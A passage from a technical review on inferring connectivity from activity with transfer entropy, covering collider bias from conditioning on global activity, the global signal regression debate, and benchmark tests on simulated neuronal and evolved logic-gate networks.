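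Conditioning on global activity also creates new links. Two late units have a pairwise transfer entropy of zero, but conditioning on the average raises it to about 0.04 bits. The source's activity gives the previous signal value, and removing that from the average leaves the newest value, which is about to reach the target.

Subtracting spreads the error to every pair of units. Each residual now contains half the difference between two successive signal values, with a plus sign in the early units and a minus sign in the late ones. Successive differences share a value, so they are correlated, and every unit becomes slightly predictable from every other. The original recording had 2,500 false links, all from early units to late ones. After subtraction, all 9,900 ordered pairs have a false link of about 0.01 bits. These links are much weaker, but with 10,000 steps they are all significant.

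Conditioning on separate averages for the early and late units would fix the problem. The link from Y to X then drops to 0.0003 bits, and the false links between late units almost disappear. The analyst needs to know which units are late, but might infer this by finding the time shift at which each unit's trace best matches the average.

Brain imaging has a version of this problem because blood carries part of the shared signal and reaches different places at different times. *Correcting for Blood Arrival Time in Global Mean Regression* (Erdoğan, Tong and colleagues, 2016) adjusts the global signal for the blood's arrival time before regressing it out. *The efficacy of resting-state fMRI denoising pipelines* instead regresses out the global signal and its rate of change. Including the rate of change can absorb small timing differences but not large ones.

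### How an average creates links

The false links between late units are a case of *collider bias*. A collider is a variable with more than one direct cause, and conditioning on it can make its causes dependent even if they are otherwise unrelated. *W as the Edge of a Wedge* (2024), a paper on the foundations of quantum physics, gives the example of a college that admits students for either academic or athletic excellence. Even if the two are unrelated in the general population, an admitted student who is a poor athlete is more likely to be a good scholar, because otherwise the college would not have admitted them. Selecting cases is a form of conditioning, so looking only at admitted students conditions on admission.

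Global activity is a collider because every unit contributes to it. Take two unconnected units, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. X is independent noise at every step, and Y has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. The pairwise transfer entropy is zero in both directions. Suppose the analyst then conditions on their sum at the target's time step, X(t+1) + Y(t+1).

The sum alone reduces the error variance for X(t+1) from 1 to 1/2. An observer who also has Y(t) can predict Y(t+1) with an error variance of 0.19, and subtracting that prediction from the sum leaves a good estimate of X(t+1). Its error variance is 0.19/1.19 = 0.16, so

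TE(Y→X | sum) = ½ log₂( 0.5 / 0.16 ) = 0.82 bits

This is stronger than most real links in the earlier examples, although X is pure noise that nothing in the system can influence.

The error shrinks quickly as more units enter the average. If the additional units are independent and have the same variance, it falls roughly with the square of their number:

| Units in the average | False transfer entropy from Y to X (bits) |
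|---|---|
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.007 |
| 30 | 0.0007 |
| 100 | 0.00006 |

With 10,000 steps, the error can be distinguished from chance in networks of up to about 45 units. It therefore does the most harm in the small networks that researchers often use to test these methods. It can also affect larger networks, because a few units with very large activity can dominate the average. Rescaling each trace to the same variance before averaging reduces that risk.

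Selecting steps produces the same error, but smaller. If the analyst keeps only the steps where the sum of the two units is below its mean, the Gaussian formula gives 0.13 bits from Y to X instead of 0.82.

Taking the average at the source's time step avoids the error in this example because nothing at time t carries information about X's next value, but collider bias can still occur in other networks. Suppose a network has three units, and Z drives Y one step later while X affects neither. If the analyst conditions on the sum of all three at the source's step, that sum together with X and Y determines Z exactly. With variances of 1 throughout, this creates a false link of 0.29 bits from X to Y.

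A *leave-two-out average*, which omits the source and the target, prevents this. It takes almost no extra computation, because the analyst can get it from the full average:

G without i and j = ( N G(t) − hᵢ(t) − hⱼ(t) ) / ( N − 2 )

In the three-unit network this average is just Z, and the false link disappears. But leaving both units out of the average doesn't remove every collider, and false links between late units still arise.

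*Re-examining Granger Causality with Causal Bayesian Networks and Reichenbachs Principles* (2025) points out the same weakness in multivariate Granger tests and proposes accepting a link only if both the pairwise and multivariate tests find it. The pairwise test rejects links that appear only because of conditioning, and the multivariate test rejects indirect ones. For global activity, the rule would remove the false links from Y to X, from X to Y in the three-unit network, and between late units. However, it also rejects real links that only a conditional test can find, such as the inputs to an XOR gate.

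### How an average hides a hub

Conditioning on global activity can also remove a real influence from the estimate. Suppose one hub drives 99 other units, each of which receives the hub's value one step later and adds its own noise. The hub takes a fresh random value at every step, and its values and the noise each have a variance of 1. Knowing the hub's previous value halves the variance of the error in predicting any of the 99 units, from 2 to 1, so the correct transfer entropy from the hub to each unit is ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits.

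The analyst now conditions on the average of the 98 other followers at the target's time step. They have all just received the same value from the hub, so their average reveals it with an error variance of 1/99. The hub's own trace adds almost nothing, and

TE(hub→Y | G(t+1)) = ½ log₂( 1 + 1/99 ) = 0.007 bits

Conditioning on global activity removes 99% of the transfer entropy of the network's strongest driver because that unit drives all the others. The link would still be detectable in a long recording, but a threshold that keeps only the strongest links would probably discard it.

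Subtracting the average of the followers from each trace also removes the hub's influence, because that average is nearly identical to the hub's previous value. Less than 0.0001 bits of transfer entropy remain. Keeping only the time steps where G(t+1) is below its mean does less damage because it removes global activity less thoroughly, and the hub retains about 0.22 bits.

If the analyst instead takes the average one step earlier, the hub's link keeps its full 0.5 bits, because the followers have not yet received the hub's current value. The table compares the two choices. The average leaves out the source and the target in every row except the third, where the network has no other units.

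| Case | Correct value | No conditioning | Average at source's step | Average at target's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal with memory, same delay | 0 | 0.064 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 |
| Shared signal that reaches half the units late (early to late) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Two unconnected units | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Hub to one of its 99 followers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.007 |

Conditioning on global activity at the source's step, G(t), is the better choice in this table. It can still lower the measured transfer entropy from a hub whose activity has memory, because the followers' present activity then helps to predict what the hub is about to send. If the hub's values have a correlation of 0.9 from step to step, conditioning on G(t) lowers its transfer entropy from 0.34 to 0.13 bits, which is still far above chance.

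Stetter and colleagues used G at the target's time step to exclude every target value that fell inside a burst. Collider bias should be small in their case, because their threshold is coarse and G averages over 100 neurons. Using the target's step is harder to justify when an analyst adds the exact value of G to the conditioning set.

Partial Granger causality, which *Uncovering Interactions in the Frequency Domain* presents as a way to deal with external inputs and unmeasured variables, has the same problem. When the prediction errors of all the series rise and fall together at the same step, the method treats the shared part as the effect of a hidden common input and removes it. But when the analyst leaves the hub's past out of the model to test its contribution, the hub's influence becomes a shared error in all its followers. The method removes this error too, leaving the hub with the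 same 0.007 bits.

Partial Granger causality completely eliminates hidden inputs only if they influence all the measured variables equally, according to *Construction of functional brain connectivity networks from fMRI data*. *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (2019) modifies the method to make it more robust to hidden common inputs.

Links that come from a shared input are false, but some that come from a collective rhythm reflect real influence. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (Elvira, 2026) makes a similar distinction for hidden variables. If breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, a link between those two is false. If one variable acts on another through a hidden third, the effect is real, and the link is wrong only in appearing direct. Conditioning on global activity removes both kinds of link, and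 the transfer entropy value does not show which kind was removed.

### One average or several

Conditioning on a single average means assuming that the network has a single common mode. Suppose instead that 100 units form two modules of 50, each with its own shared signal. The two signals are independent of each other, and each has a correlation of 0.9 from one step to the next. As before, no unit influences any other.

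| Conditioning at the source's step | False link within a module (bits) | False link between modules (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | 0 |
| One average of all other units | 0.036 | 0.032 |
| One average per module | 0.0002 | 0 |

Conditioning on a single average weakens the false links within each module by less than half and creates new ones between modules. The average mixes the two modules' signals, so knowing the activity of a unit in one module helps to recover the other module's signal. The graph has 4,900 false links without any correction and 9,900, the maximum possible, with the single average.

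Thresholds on global activity can also miss bursts confined to one module. Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, applied generalized transfer entropy to simulated networks of 512 neurons in 64 modules, modelled on laboratory cultures in which bursts can stay within part of the network. If all eight neurons of one module fire together, the share of active neurons rises by only 1.6 percentage points. A threshold that excludes network-wide bursts would leave this local burst in the data, where it would cause the same confusion between direct and indirect influence.

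An analyst who doesn't know the modules can look for them in the traces using *principal components*, which are weighted averages of the units, chosen to account for as much variance as possible. In the two-module network, the first two components together capture both signals. Because the weights can be negative, the components also capture a signal that raises some units and lowers others, which a plain average misses.

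Ordinary principal components combine the units' activity at a single time step, so a signal that reaches units at different times is spread over several components. In *FNETS*, Barigozzi, Cho and Owens (2022) use a dynamic version that allows for delays. Their method removes a few common factors, then fits a linear model to the remainder with a penalty that sets most possible links to zero. They tested it on simulations and financial data. In a set of up to 46 volatility series from 2008 and 2009, the variance of the largest component grew in proportion to the number of series, a sign of a factor that affects them all. A model fitted without removing that factor showed no meaningful pattern of links.

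The analyst can also use that growth to choose the number of factors, because components that reflect a common factor keep growing as series are added, while the others stay below a fixed limit. Barigozzi and colleagues also assume that the shocks behind the common factors are uncorrelated with those behind the individual series. A recurrent network's common mode may not meet this assumption, which is plausible for an external input but not for a rhythm that the units generate themselves. The method would also remove the hub's signal, since the 99 units that copy it form a very large component.

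Elvira describes another approach, which splits the table of estimated influences into a *low-rank* part, the broad patterns that a few hidden factors can explain, and a *sparse* part, the few specific links left over. The split works if the real network is sparse, but the recurrent weights of an artificial network are often almost all nonzero, and some of the broad patterns may come from real connections. In the random excitatory–inhibitory networks of Martorell and colleagues, for instance, the average weights that produce the collective oscillation form a low-rank pattern, so this correction would attribute real connections to a hidden factor.

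Conditioning on selected units avoids using an average. PCMCI, which Elvira reviews, first estimates a small set of likely drivers for each unit. It then tests each link while conditioning on the target's other likely drivers and on the source's likely drivers. This protects the hub because its followers do not drive one another. But Elvira notes that the method assumes the recording contains every relevant driver.

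A few selected units are a poor substitute for a shared signal that was not recorded. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, conditioning on one other unit lowers the false link from 0.064 to 0.034 bits, and conditioning on ten lowers it to 0.003. Conditioning on the average of all 98 other units lowers it to 0.00005. With 10,000 time steps, a stepwise search would keep adding units that together approximate the signal, and would accept roughly twenty false sources for every target before it stopped.

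Conditioning on selected units is therefore better for specific influences between units, while conditioning on averages is better for a diffuse signal that every unit reflects weakly. An analyst can combine them by adding one or more averages to the condition before searching for sources. The result then depends on which variables the analyst chooses. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) warns that leaving out common causes and including colliders can both create false links, and concludes that a Granger graph is not serious evidence of causation unless the analysis starts from a well-justified model of the system.

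### The dispute over global signal regression

Since 2009, brain imaging researchers have argued about subtracting global activity. The *global signal* is the average over all the voxels, or small volumes, in a brain scan, and *global signal regression* removes it from each voxel's trace. The debate is mostly about correlations rather than transfer entropy, but the operation is the same.

The dispute began with a 2005 analysis that used global signal regression. It found that the resting brain seemed to contain two large networks, with activity in one rising when activity in the other fell. In 2009, groups led by Kevin Murphy and Michael Fox examined whether the regression had produced this opposition, and they made opposite recommendations.

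Both groups agreed that once the average has been removed, the regression coefficients between any chosen voxel and the whole brain must average exactly zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. For example, if ten independent units have equal variance, subtracting their average gives every pair a correlation of −1/9.

Murphy's group concluded that researchers should not use the method because it could create the opposing networks. Fox's group replied that the mathematics requires negative correlations somewhere but does not determine where they appear. Fox's group also found features of the opposing networks that regression could not explain, and the corrected correlations matched the brain's anatomy better.

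*The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons* (Gotts, Saad and colleagues, 2013) strengthened the case against the method with scans of people with autism and a matched control group. Regression changed the rank order of the correlations instead of just lowering them all, and it reversed the direction of differences between the groups. A change in rank order is worse for an inferred graph than a uniform shift, because it changes which links are strongest and therefore which pass the threshold.

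Murphy and Fox, the two original opponents, later wrote a joint review, *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017). They agreed that the method is neither right nor wrong in itself, because the global signal contains both brain activity and contamination from breathing, heartbeat and head movement. In their analogy of a windy pond, someone who wants to know the wind's direction needs the ripples that cover the whole surface, while someone looking for where a pebble fell in should remove them. They also note that a result that appears only after correction is not necessarily an artefact, since the correction may have been needed to reveal it.

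More recent evidence is mixed. In *Global signal regression reduces connectivity patterns related to physiological signals*, Xifra-Porxas, Kassinopoulos and colleagues (2025) simultaneously recorded brain scans, electrical activity from the scalp, heart rate and breathing in 11 people. The global signal correlated at about 0.6 with the effects of heart rate and breathing, but only about −0.1 with the strength of electrical brain rhythms. Regressing it out reduced the connectivity patterns that came from the body and had no significant effect on those associated with the electrical rhythms. The team concluded that the benefits outweigh the loss. But with only 11 people, the study could easily have missed a real loss, and scalp electrodes pick up little activity from deep in the brain.

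In *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model*, Fasoli, Coletta and colleagues (2026) simulated 34 regions of the mouse cortex with connections taken from anatomical data. The model did not include heartbeat, breathing or input from deeper brain areas. Activity in its regions was still mostly positively correlated, and regressing out the global signal revealed opposing networks like those in real mice. After this regression, the correlations across all pairs of regions in the model correlated at 0.57 with those in the mice, although the team had not fitted the model to regressed data.

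The simulation supports part of each position. The opposing networks can arise from real anatomy, as Fox's group argued, but interactions between regions can also generate a global signal, so regressing that signal out may remove genuine brain activity. The simulation doesn't show how much of the global signal in a living mouse arises this way.

The main argument for regression in brain imaging is that it removes contamination from the body. An artificial network has no direct counterpart to this contamination, because everything in the average comes from the input or from the units themselves. Murphy and Fox mention the alternative of recording the suspected contaminants and removing only those, which is much easier in software than in a scanner. An analyst who has saved a network's input can condition on it instead of on global activity. This targets the common mode that comes from outside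 and leaves the collective rhythm in the traces. In a network without noise, though, it also removes much of the variation that transfer entropy depends on.

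## Tests on simulated neuronal networks with known wiring

Simulated neurons are a good test of transfer entropy because the researcher knows every connection and can record every cell. Like the units of a recurrent artificial network, they respond non-linearly, feed back into one another and easily fall into collective activity. They differ in that they communicate by brief pulses called spikes, and their connections take a few milliseconds to act.

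### Bursts and quiet periods

Stetter and colleagues used a simulated network of 100 neurons to develop generalized transfer entropy, which leaves out time steps when activity across the network is high. All the neurons were excitatory, so a spike in one made its targets more likely to fire. Each ordered pair had a 12% chance of a connection, giving about 1,200 links among 9,900 pairs. They adjusted the links' strength until the network burst about once every ten seconds. In a full burst, more than 90% of the neurons typically fired within 50 milliseconds, compared with less than 10% between bursts.

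They simulated 60 minutes of activity and converted the spikes into the signal a camera would record from neurons treated with a calcium-sensitive dye. Each spike made a neuron brighter at once, and the glow faded over about a second. In many tests, some of each neuron's light also leaked into its neighbours' signals, as it does under a real microscope. This leak is a common mode that comes from the measurement rather than the network.

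The team sorted the frame-to-frame changes in brightness into three levels, computed generalized transfer entropy with two steps of history, and kept the highest-scoring 10% of pairs. They based this cutoff on a rough prior estimate of how densely such networks are connected, not on a significance test.

To find out which periods were informative, they divided the time steps into seven ranges of global activity and built a separate graph from each. They compared the graphs by their true positive rate at a false positive rate of 10%. Guessing would also score 10%. The quietest range scored about 70% and the next three about 45%. The two highest ranges, which covered fully developed bursts, scored no better than guessing.

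The quietest range did best because it had more data, with about a hundred times as many time steps as the highest range. When the team gave every range the same number of steps, performance in the quietest range fell almost to chance because noise hid its few spikes. The second-quietest range then did best, and performance during full bursts was still at chance. The final method therefore pools the two quietest ranges.

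With this selection, the method found up to 75% of the real links at a false positive rate of 10% in networks with tightly connected groups. Where neurons connected mainly to those nearby, it typically found 60%. Even at the 75% rate, about half the links in the resulting graph are false (870, against 890 real ones), because unconnected pairs outnumber real links by seven to one. A stricter cutoff raises the share of real links. In one network with mainly local connections, the top 10% of pairs included about 600 real links and 400 false ones, whereas a random choice of the same size would have included about 120 real links.

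Without the team's two changes, transfer entropy did worse than guessing, which they attribute largely to the slow camera. The changes were to include the source's activity in the same frame and to leave out the bursts. Either one was enough to beat guessing, and the two together did much better than either alone.

The team also tested cross-correlation (the correlation between two traces at a time shift), mutual information and Granger causality. They made the same two changes to all three, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

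| Measure | Without leaked light | With leaked light |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | Good, especially in clustered networks | Near chance |
| Granger causality | Worse overall, but better in clustered networks | Near chance |
| Mutual information | Good near the best activity threshold, poor elsewhere | Large drop, though it can still do well in a narrow range of thresholds |
| Generalized transfer entropy, two steps of history | Good over a wide range of thresholds | At least about 40% of real links at the best threshold |

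Generalized transfer entropy with only one step of history also deteriorated badly once light leaked between neurons. With thirty minutes of recording, about 70% of real links were found, nearly the same as with an hour, but with six minutes only about 30% were.

Indirect influence caused fewer errors than one might expect. When one neuron drove two others that had no link between them, the graph included a false link between those two in about 20% of cases. False direct links that skipped over neurons in a chain appeared at about the same rate.

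The method was much worse at finding direction. In one highly clustered network, it recovered about 60% of the two-way connections as two-way. Only 4% of the one-way connections scored in the top 10% of pairs, fewer than the roughly 10% that choosing pairs at random would have included. Of those, 85% also had a false connection in the reverse direction. Stetter and colleagues expect faster recordings to help.

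Despite these errors, transfer entropy recovered some overall properties of the wiring. Across networks with different amounts of clustering, inferred and true clustering had a correlation of 0.92. Transfer entropy identified hubs less reliably. The neurons with the most incoming transfer entropy had more real connections than average only when the analysis used moderately low activity, just before or early in a burst.

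### Inhibitory connections

Inhibitory neurons make their targets less likely to fire. Orlandi and colleagues added them to a similar simulated network of 100 neurons and applied the same method unchanged. After excluding the bursts, they found about 80% of the real links at a false positive rate of 10%. This required the neurons to fire often enough between bursts. Further simulations suggested that weakly stimulating the whole network could raise a firing rate that was too low.

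Transfer entropy does not show whether a link is excitatory or inhibitory, because a source that suppresses its target can improve the prediction as much as one that excites it. Orlandi and colleagues suggest identifying each neuron's type separately, for instance by staining, and assuming that all its outgoing links are of that type. They also suggest recording the network again after blocking inhibition with a drug and comparing the two graphs. They found that the second approach could work well in simulation but would be extremely uncertain with current laboratory methods.

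They also ran a new simulation with the inferred wiring. Its firing and bursting rates did not differ significantly from those of the original network, while a randomly rewired network behaved very differently. This check is useful when the true wiring is unknown, but passing it proves little because, as they point out, very different circuits can produce the same activity.

### The connectomics challenge

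The Connectomics Challenge, a public competition in 2014, used generalized transfer entropy as its baseline. The organisers provided simulated calcium recordings, each 179,500 time steps long, from networks of 1,000 neurons. Each network had about 15,000 links, or 1.5% of all ordered pairs of neurons. Entrants ranked the pairs, and the organisers scored the rankings by the area under the ROC curve (AUC).

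Sutera, Joly and colleagues (2014), in *Simple connectome inference from partial correlation statistics in calcium imaging*, describe the winning entry. It relied on *partial correlation*, the correlation that remains between two neurons once a linear model has accounted for all the others. If P is the inverse of the table of covariances between neurons, the partial correlation between i and j is

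−Pᵢⱼ / √( Pᵢᵢ Pⱼⱼ )

Before this step, the team filtered the recordings to reduce noise and isolate the sudden rises in brightness that indicate spikes. They also gave less weight to spikes that occurred when global activity was high, which reduced the influence of bursts without excluding them.

The table shows their results averaged over four networks. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve, where guessing would score about 0.015.

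| Method | AUC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation, unfiltered recordings | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Partial correlation, filtered | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Partial correlation, filtered and weighted by global activity | 0.93 | 0.32 |
| Partial correlation, tuned for the competition | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary correlation, filtered | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| GENIE3, a method from genetics | 0.89 | 0.23 |
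| Generalized transfer entropy | 0.89 | 0.17 |

Generalized transfer entropy performed only slightly better than ordinary correlation, and the area under the precision–recall curve was about twice as large for partial correlation as for generalized transfer entropy. Partial correlation probably did better because it conditions on every other neuron, while generalized transfer entropy considers one pair at a time. Weighting by global activity added little once the recordings had been filtered and the model included the other neurons.

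The comparison is somewhat biased against transfer entropy, because Sutera and colleagues used the organisers' settings for it but refined their own method over 145 entries. They think the tuned version of their method overfits the simulator, but a simpler version that averaged over filter settings did almost as well, with a precision–recall area of 0.39.

The scoring also gave little reward for direction, which partial correlation cannot determine because it is the same both ways. On one of the networks, a perfect map of which neurons were linked, without any directions, would have had an AUC of 0.995. When the team added information about direction, the AUC rose by 0.001 at most. The competition therefore provides good evidence that conditioning on other neurons helps to find links, but little evidence about which method best identifies which neuron drives which.

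### Recovery across dynamical regimes

Stetter and colleagues compared quiet and bursting periods within the same simulation, whereas Barjuan and colleagues varied the conditions that produce them. They used the modular networks of 512 neurons described earlier, 80% of them excitatory, and built versions with four average lengths of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. More than half of the links stayed within a module when axons were short, but only 16% did when they were longest. The share of all possible links that existed rose from about 1% to 4% as axons lengthened.

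For each axon length, the team ran 72 combinations of excitatory strength and background noise, for 200 seconds each, and computed generalized transfer entropy from the spikes. They kept pairs whose scores were at least one, two or three standard deviations above the mean. The table gives the best recall and the best precision under any combination, so the two may come from different combinations.

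| Average axon length | Recall, 1 SD | Precision, 1 SD | Recall, 3 SD | Precision, 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 mm | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 mm | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 mm | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Even in the best conditions, only about half of the inferred connections existed in the simulated network. The short recordings may be part of the reason, since Stetter and colleagues lost a lot of accuracy when they cut theirs to six minutes, although spike times contain more information per second than a calcium signal.

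Recovery was best when excitation and noise were balanced. Strong excitation with little noise synchronised the network, and weak excitation with a lot of noise made the neurons fire almost at random. The good combinations lay in a band between these extremes, where stronger excitation needed more noise. The team located this band using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

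In networks with longer axons, this band roughly coincided with the conditions in which global activity varied most evenly over its possible range, but the match was weak in the most modular networks. An analyst can measure global activity without knowing the wiring, but can't rely on it to locate the band in every network.

The number of inferred links was a poor guide to the number of real links. In the network with the shortest axons, the loosest threshold found up to 90% of the real links, but its precision never exceeded 16%. The inferred graph must have had at least about 5.6 times (0.90/0.16) as many links as the real network. Even the strictest threshold gave too many links in this network, though it gave too few on average in the networks with axons of 1.5 and 3 mm. The inferred graphs also had too many two-way links in every configuration, the same error that Stetter and colleagues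 found.

### One wiring, several graphs

A network can also settle into different patterns of activity without any change in its wiring or parameters. In *Dynamic Effective Connectivity of Inter-Areal Brain Circuits*, Battaglia, Witt and colleagues simulated two or three brain areas, modeling each as thousands of spiking neurons or with a simplified equation for its average firing rate. Every area had the same internal wiring, and the connections between areas had equal strengths and delays in both directions, so the wiring favored no area over another.

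Each area produced a rhythm of about 50 cycles per second. The team computed transfer entropy between the areas' average signals and found three kinds of graph, depending on the strength of the connections between them:

| Coupling between areas | Rhythms | Inferred graph |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Regular, with one area consistently ahead | Arrows only from areas that are ahead to areas that are behind |
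| Intermediate | Less regular, especially in the area behind | Arrows both ways, but stronger from the area ahead |
| Strong | Equally irregular, with the lead changing constantly | Equal arrows both ways |

At weak coupling, either of two areas could lead, so the same circuit could produce an arrow from A to B or from B to A. Three areas could produce six different graphs. A brief pulse at the right moment in the rhythm could switch the circuit from one graph to another.

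The one-way graphs misrepresent the wiring but may still show which area influences the other. A signal has more effect if it arrives when its target is ready to respond, and the delay between the rhythms favours signals from the area whose rhythm is ahead. Battaglia and colleagues also found that the information carried by individual spikes followed the direction of the arrows. This difference between wiring and influence resembles the earlier example of a saturated tanh unit.

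Pooling recordings from several such states gives an average that may match none of them. Even an accurate graph of one state can give the wrong direction of influence in another.

### Pairwise and multivariate estimates

In *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information*, Novelli and Lizier (2021) compared pairwise and multivariate methods on networks with known wiring. They used two maps of connections in the macaque brain and several kinds of artificial networks, including lattice, random and modular ones. They simulated activity with linear equations and with a neural mass model, in which each unit represents the average activity of a population of neurons.

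With long recordings, multivariate transfer entropy captured the main properties of every type of network. Pairwise methods could find more of the real links in short recordings, but, as the theory predicts, they accepted more false ones as the amount of data grew. The false links made the networks look more clustered than they were. Novelli and Lizier warn that even a few false links can severely distort measures of clustering.

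In the earlier tests of the multivariate algorithm by Novelli and colleagues, precision and recall both averaged above 98% with 10,000 time steps. These results are far better than those for generalized transfer entropy, but the tests were also easier because they had no calcium signals, leaked light or network-wide bursts. *Inferring effective networks of spiking neurons using a continuous-time estimator* (2025) combines a multivariate search with an estimator that works directly on spike times. Earlier attempts to map spiking networks with transfer entropy considered one pair of neurons at a time and sorted the spikes into time bins.

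Pairwise estimates can also recover the wiring in the right conditions. In *Digital System Reconstruction by Pairwise Transfer Entropy*, Tian, Zhou and Cai (2019) tested them on three kinds of network, each with 100 units and a 25% chance of a link between any ordered pair. The estimates correctly classified 100% of pairs as linked or unlinked in a network of detailed model neurons, 98.7% in a network of Lorenz systems (a standard model of chaos) and 100% in a network of logistic maps. Randomly shifting each neuron's spikes by up to 2 milliseconds lowered the accuracy to 99.7%.

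The method reduced each trace to zeros and ones, with a one whenever a unit fired or its activity crossed a threshold. For the neurons, it used time bins of half a millisecond, one step of history and a delay of 2.5 milliseconds. In a three-neuron example, transfer entropy was more than 100 times as high for connected pairs as for unconnected ones. In the full networks, a standard clustering algorithm could separate connected pairs from unconnected ones.

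Several conditions made this possible:

- Spikes were rare, so a neuron's sequence of zeros and ones had almost no memory. The neurons' continuous voltage, by contrast, had a memory of more than 10 milliseconds, and one step of history would not have been enough.
- Each link was weak. A spike changed the probability that its target would fire by about 0.01, so an effect that passed through two links was about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Transfer entropy grows with the square of the effect, which makes the indirect link about 10,000 times weaker than a direct one.
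- All the links in a network had the same strength. Tian and colleagues warn that if strengths vary, the scores of weak real links can overlap with those of strong indirect ones.
- Each neuron received its own random input, so there was no external common mode.

A trained artificial network will rarely meet these conditions. An analyst could turn its traces into rare threshold crossings, as Tian and colleagues did for the two chaotic systems, but that wouldn't make the weights equal or remove a shared input. The analyst also can't use shorter time bins to remove memory when the network updates in fixed steps. Tian and colleagues had the same problem with the logistic maps and needed a second step of target history.

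### False links in strongly recurrent circuits

In a strongly recurrent circuit, neurons with no direct connection can be highly correlated. Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed in 2020 that inference methods tend to add false links between such neurons, even with unlimited data from every cell. *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling*, Fiete Lab's short summary of the work, attributes this to a mismatch between the dynamics that produced the data and the statistical model used to analyse them.

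Once a good method has accounted for the neurons that actually drive a target, a neuron that is merely correlated with them should not improve the prediction of the target. But if the method's model of the drivers' effect is slightly wrong, some of that effect remains unexplained, and the correlated neuron helps to predict it.

In principle, conditional transfer entropy avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a particular form of dynamics. If the assumptions of Sun and colleagues' theorem are met, strong correlations between units make no difference. In practice, binning, short histories and the Gaussian formula can all have the same effect as a wrong model.

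Suppose Z drives Y with a weight of 1, while X has no effect on Y but has a correlation of 0.9 with Z. X, Z and the noise in Y all have a variance of 1. If the analyst conditions on Z's exact value, the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero. If the analyst records only whether Z is above or below its mean, 36% of Z's variance remains unknown. X then helps predict Y, and the Gaussian formula gives a false link of 0.13 bits, which more data would not reduce. If the correlation between X and Z were 0.3, the same binning would give a false link of only 0.007 bits.

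Das and Fiete's explanation therefore applies to most estimates of transfer entropy made in practice, though not to the quantity itself. It applies even more strongly to pairwise estimates.

They propose suppressing the circuit's activity to push it far from its usual state, then recording it shortly afterwards. They say this could reduce the error, but don't claim it would remove it. The experimenter can send the same simple input to many neurons at once and doesn't have to control each one.

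The remedy would be easy to try on an artificial network. The analyst could add a negative input to all the units for a few steps, record the activity that follows and repeat this from many starting points. Adding this input is an intervention, as is adding noise to the units. The activity would not be stationary while the network recovers, so it would be safer to estimate transfer entropy across runs, as described earlier.

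### Direct links in fast correlations

Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, reduce the effect of indirect influence by using only the fastest fluctuations. Each connection smooths out rapid changes, so a signal loses more of its fast component after two connections than after one. At a high frequency ω, the effect of a direct connection shrinks as ω⁻ᵖ and that of a two-connection path as ω⁻²ᵖ. For a common type of model neuron, p is 3/2. Raising the frequency tenfold then weakens the effect of a direct connection by a factor of about 32 and that of a two-connection path by a factor of 1,000.

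At high enough frequencies, only the direct links matter, and the correlation between neurons i and j is approximately

Cᵢⱼ ≈ Vᵢⱼ Cⱼⱼ + Cᵢᵢ Vⱼᵢ*

Here Cᵢᵢ and Cⱼⱼ are the strengths of neurons i and j's own fluctuations at that frequency, and Vᵢⱼ is the effective connection from j to i. The asterisk denotes the complex conjugate, which reverses the effect in time. The equation has two unknowns, Vᵢⱼ and Vⱼᵢ, which the analyst can separate by their timing because an effect cannot come before its cause.

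V combines a connection's weight with how strongly its target responds, much like the earlier formula for influence in a tanh network, so it is closer to the influence graph than to the wiring.

Wakhloo and Mizera proved their result for a broad class of large networks, including some with continuous activity instead of spikes. The analyst doesn't need to record every neuron or know the equations that govern them. The effect of certain shared inputs also fades at high frequencies.

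One test of the method used a simulated network of 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, with 5.6 hours of activity from 200 of the 1,000 neurons. The correlation between the true and inferred strengths was 0.99 for inhibitory connections and 0.86 for excitatory ones, which were only a quarter as strong on average. These correlations measure how well the method recovers connection strengths, but they don't show how many connections it would infer that don't exist.

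The proof applies only to networks with steady, asynchronous activity, without bursts or strong collective rhythms. The same network may meet this condition with one input and not with another. An artificial network that updates in discrete time steps also has no activity faster than one step. The nearest equivalent is to look only at effects with a delay of exactly one step, but this does not exclude every indirect link, as in the earlier chain example.

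## Tests on small artificial networks built to perform tasks

The simulated neurons in the previous tests had known wiring but no task. Training or evolving a network for a task makes some of its connections matter far more than others. It also limits what an analyst can record, because the network receives only the task's inputs. Researchers have applied transfer entropy and related measures to several such recurrent networks, with at most 16 units in each analysis.

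### Evolved circuits of logic gates

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami ran the most direct test. Their networks, called Markov Brains, consist of 16 binary neurons joined by logic gates. At each step, every gate reads two neurons and writes its result to a neuron. If several gates write to the same neuron, it becomes 1 when any of them outputs 1. A simulated genome specifies the gates and connections, and a genetic algorithm improves the circuits by copying the genomes of the better performers with random mutations.

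The circuits evolved to perform one of two tasks:

- *Motion detection*: two sensors each receive a 0 or a 1 at two successive steps, which gives 16 possible patterns. The circuit has to tell movement in one direction from movement in the other and from no movement.
- *Sound localization*: a sound reaches two "ears" at slightly different times. The circuit has to switch on whichever of five output neurons matches the direction of the sound.

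Tehrani-Saleh and Adami evolved 100 populations of circuits to detect motion and 100 to locate sounds, each over 10,000 generations, and took one of the best circuits from each population. Of the 100 circuits taken for each task, 98 detected motion perfectly and 71 located sounds perfectly.

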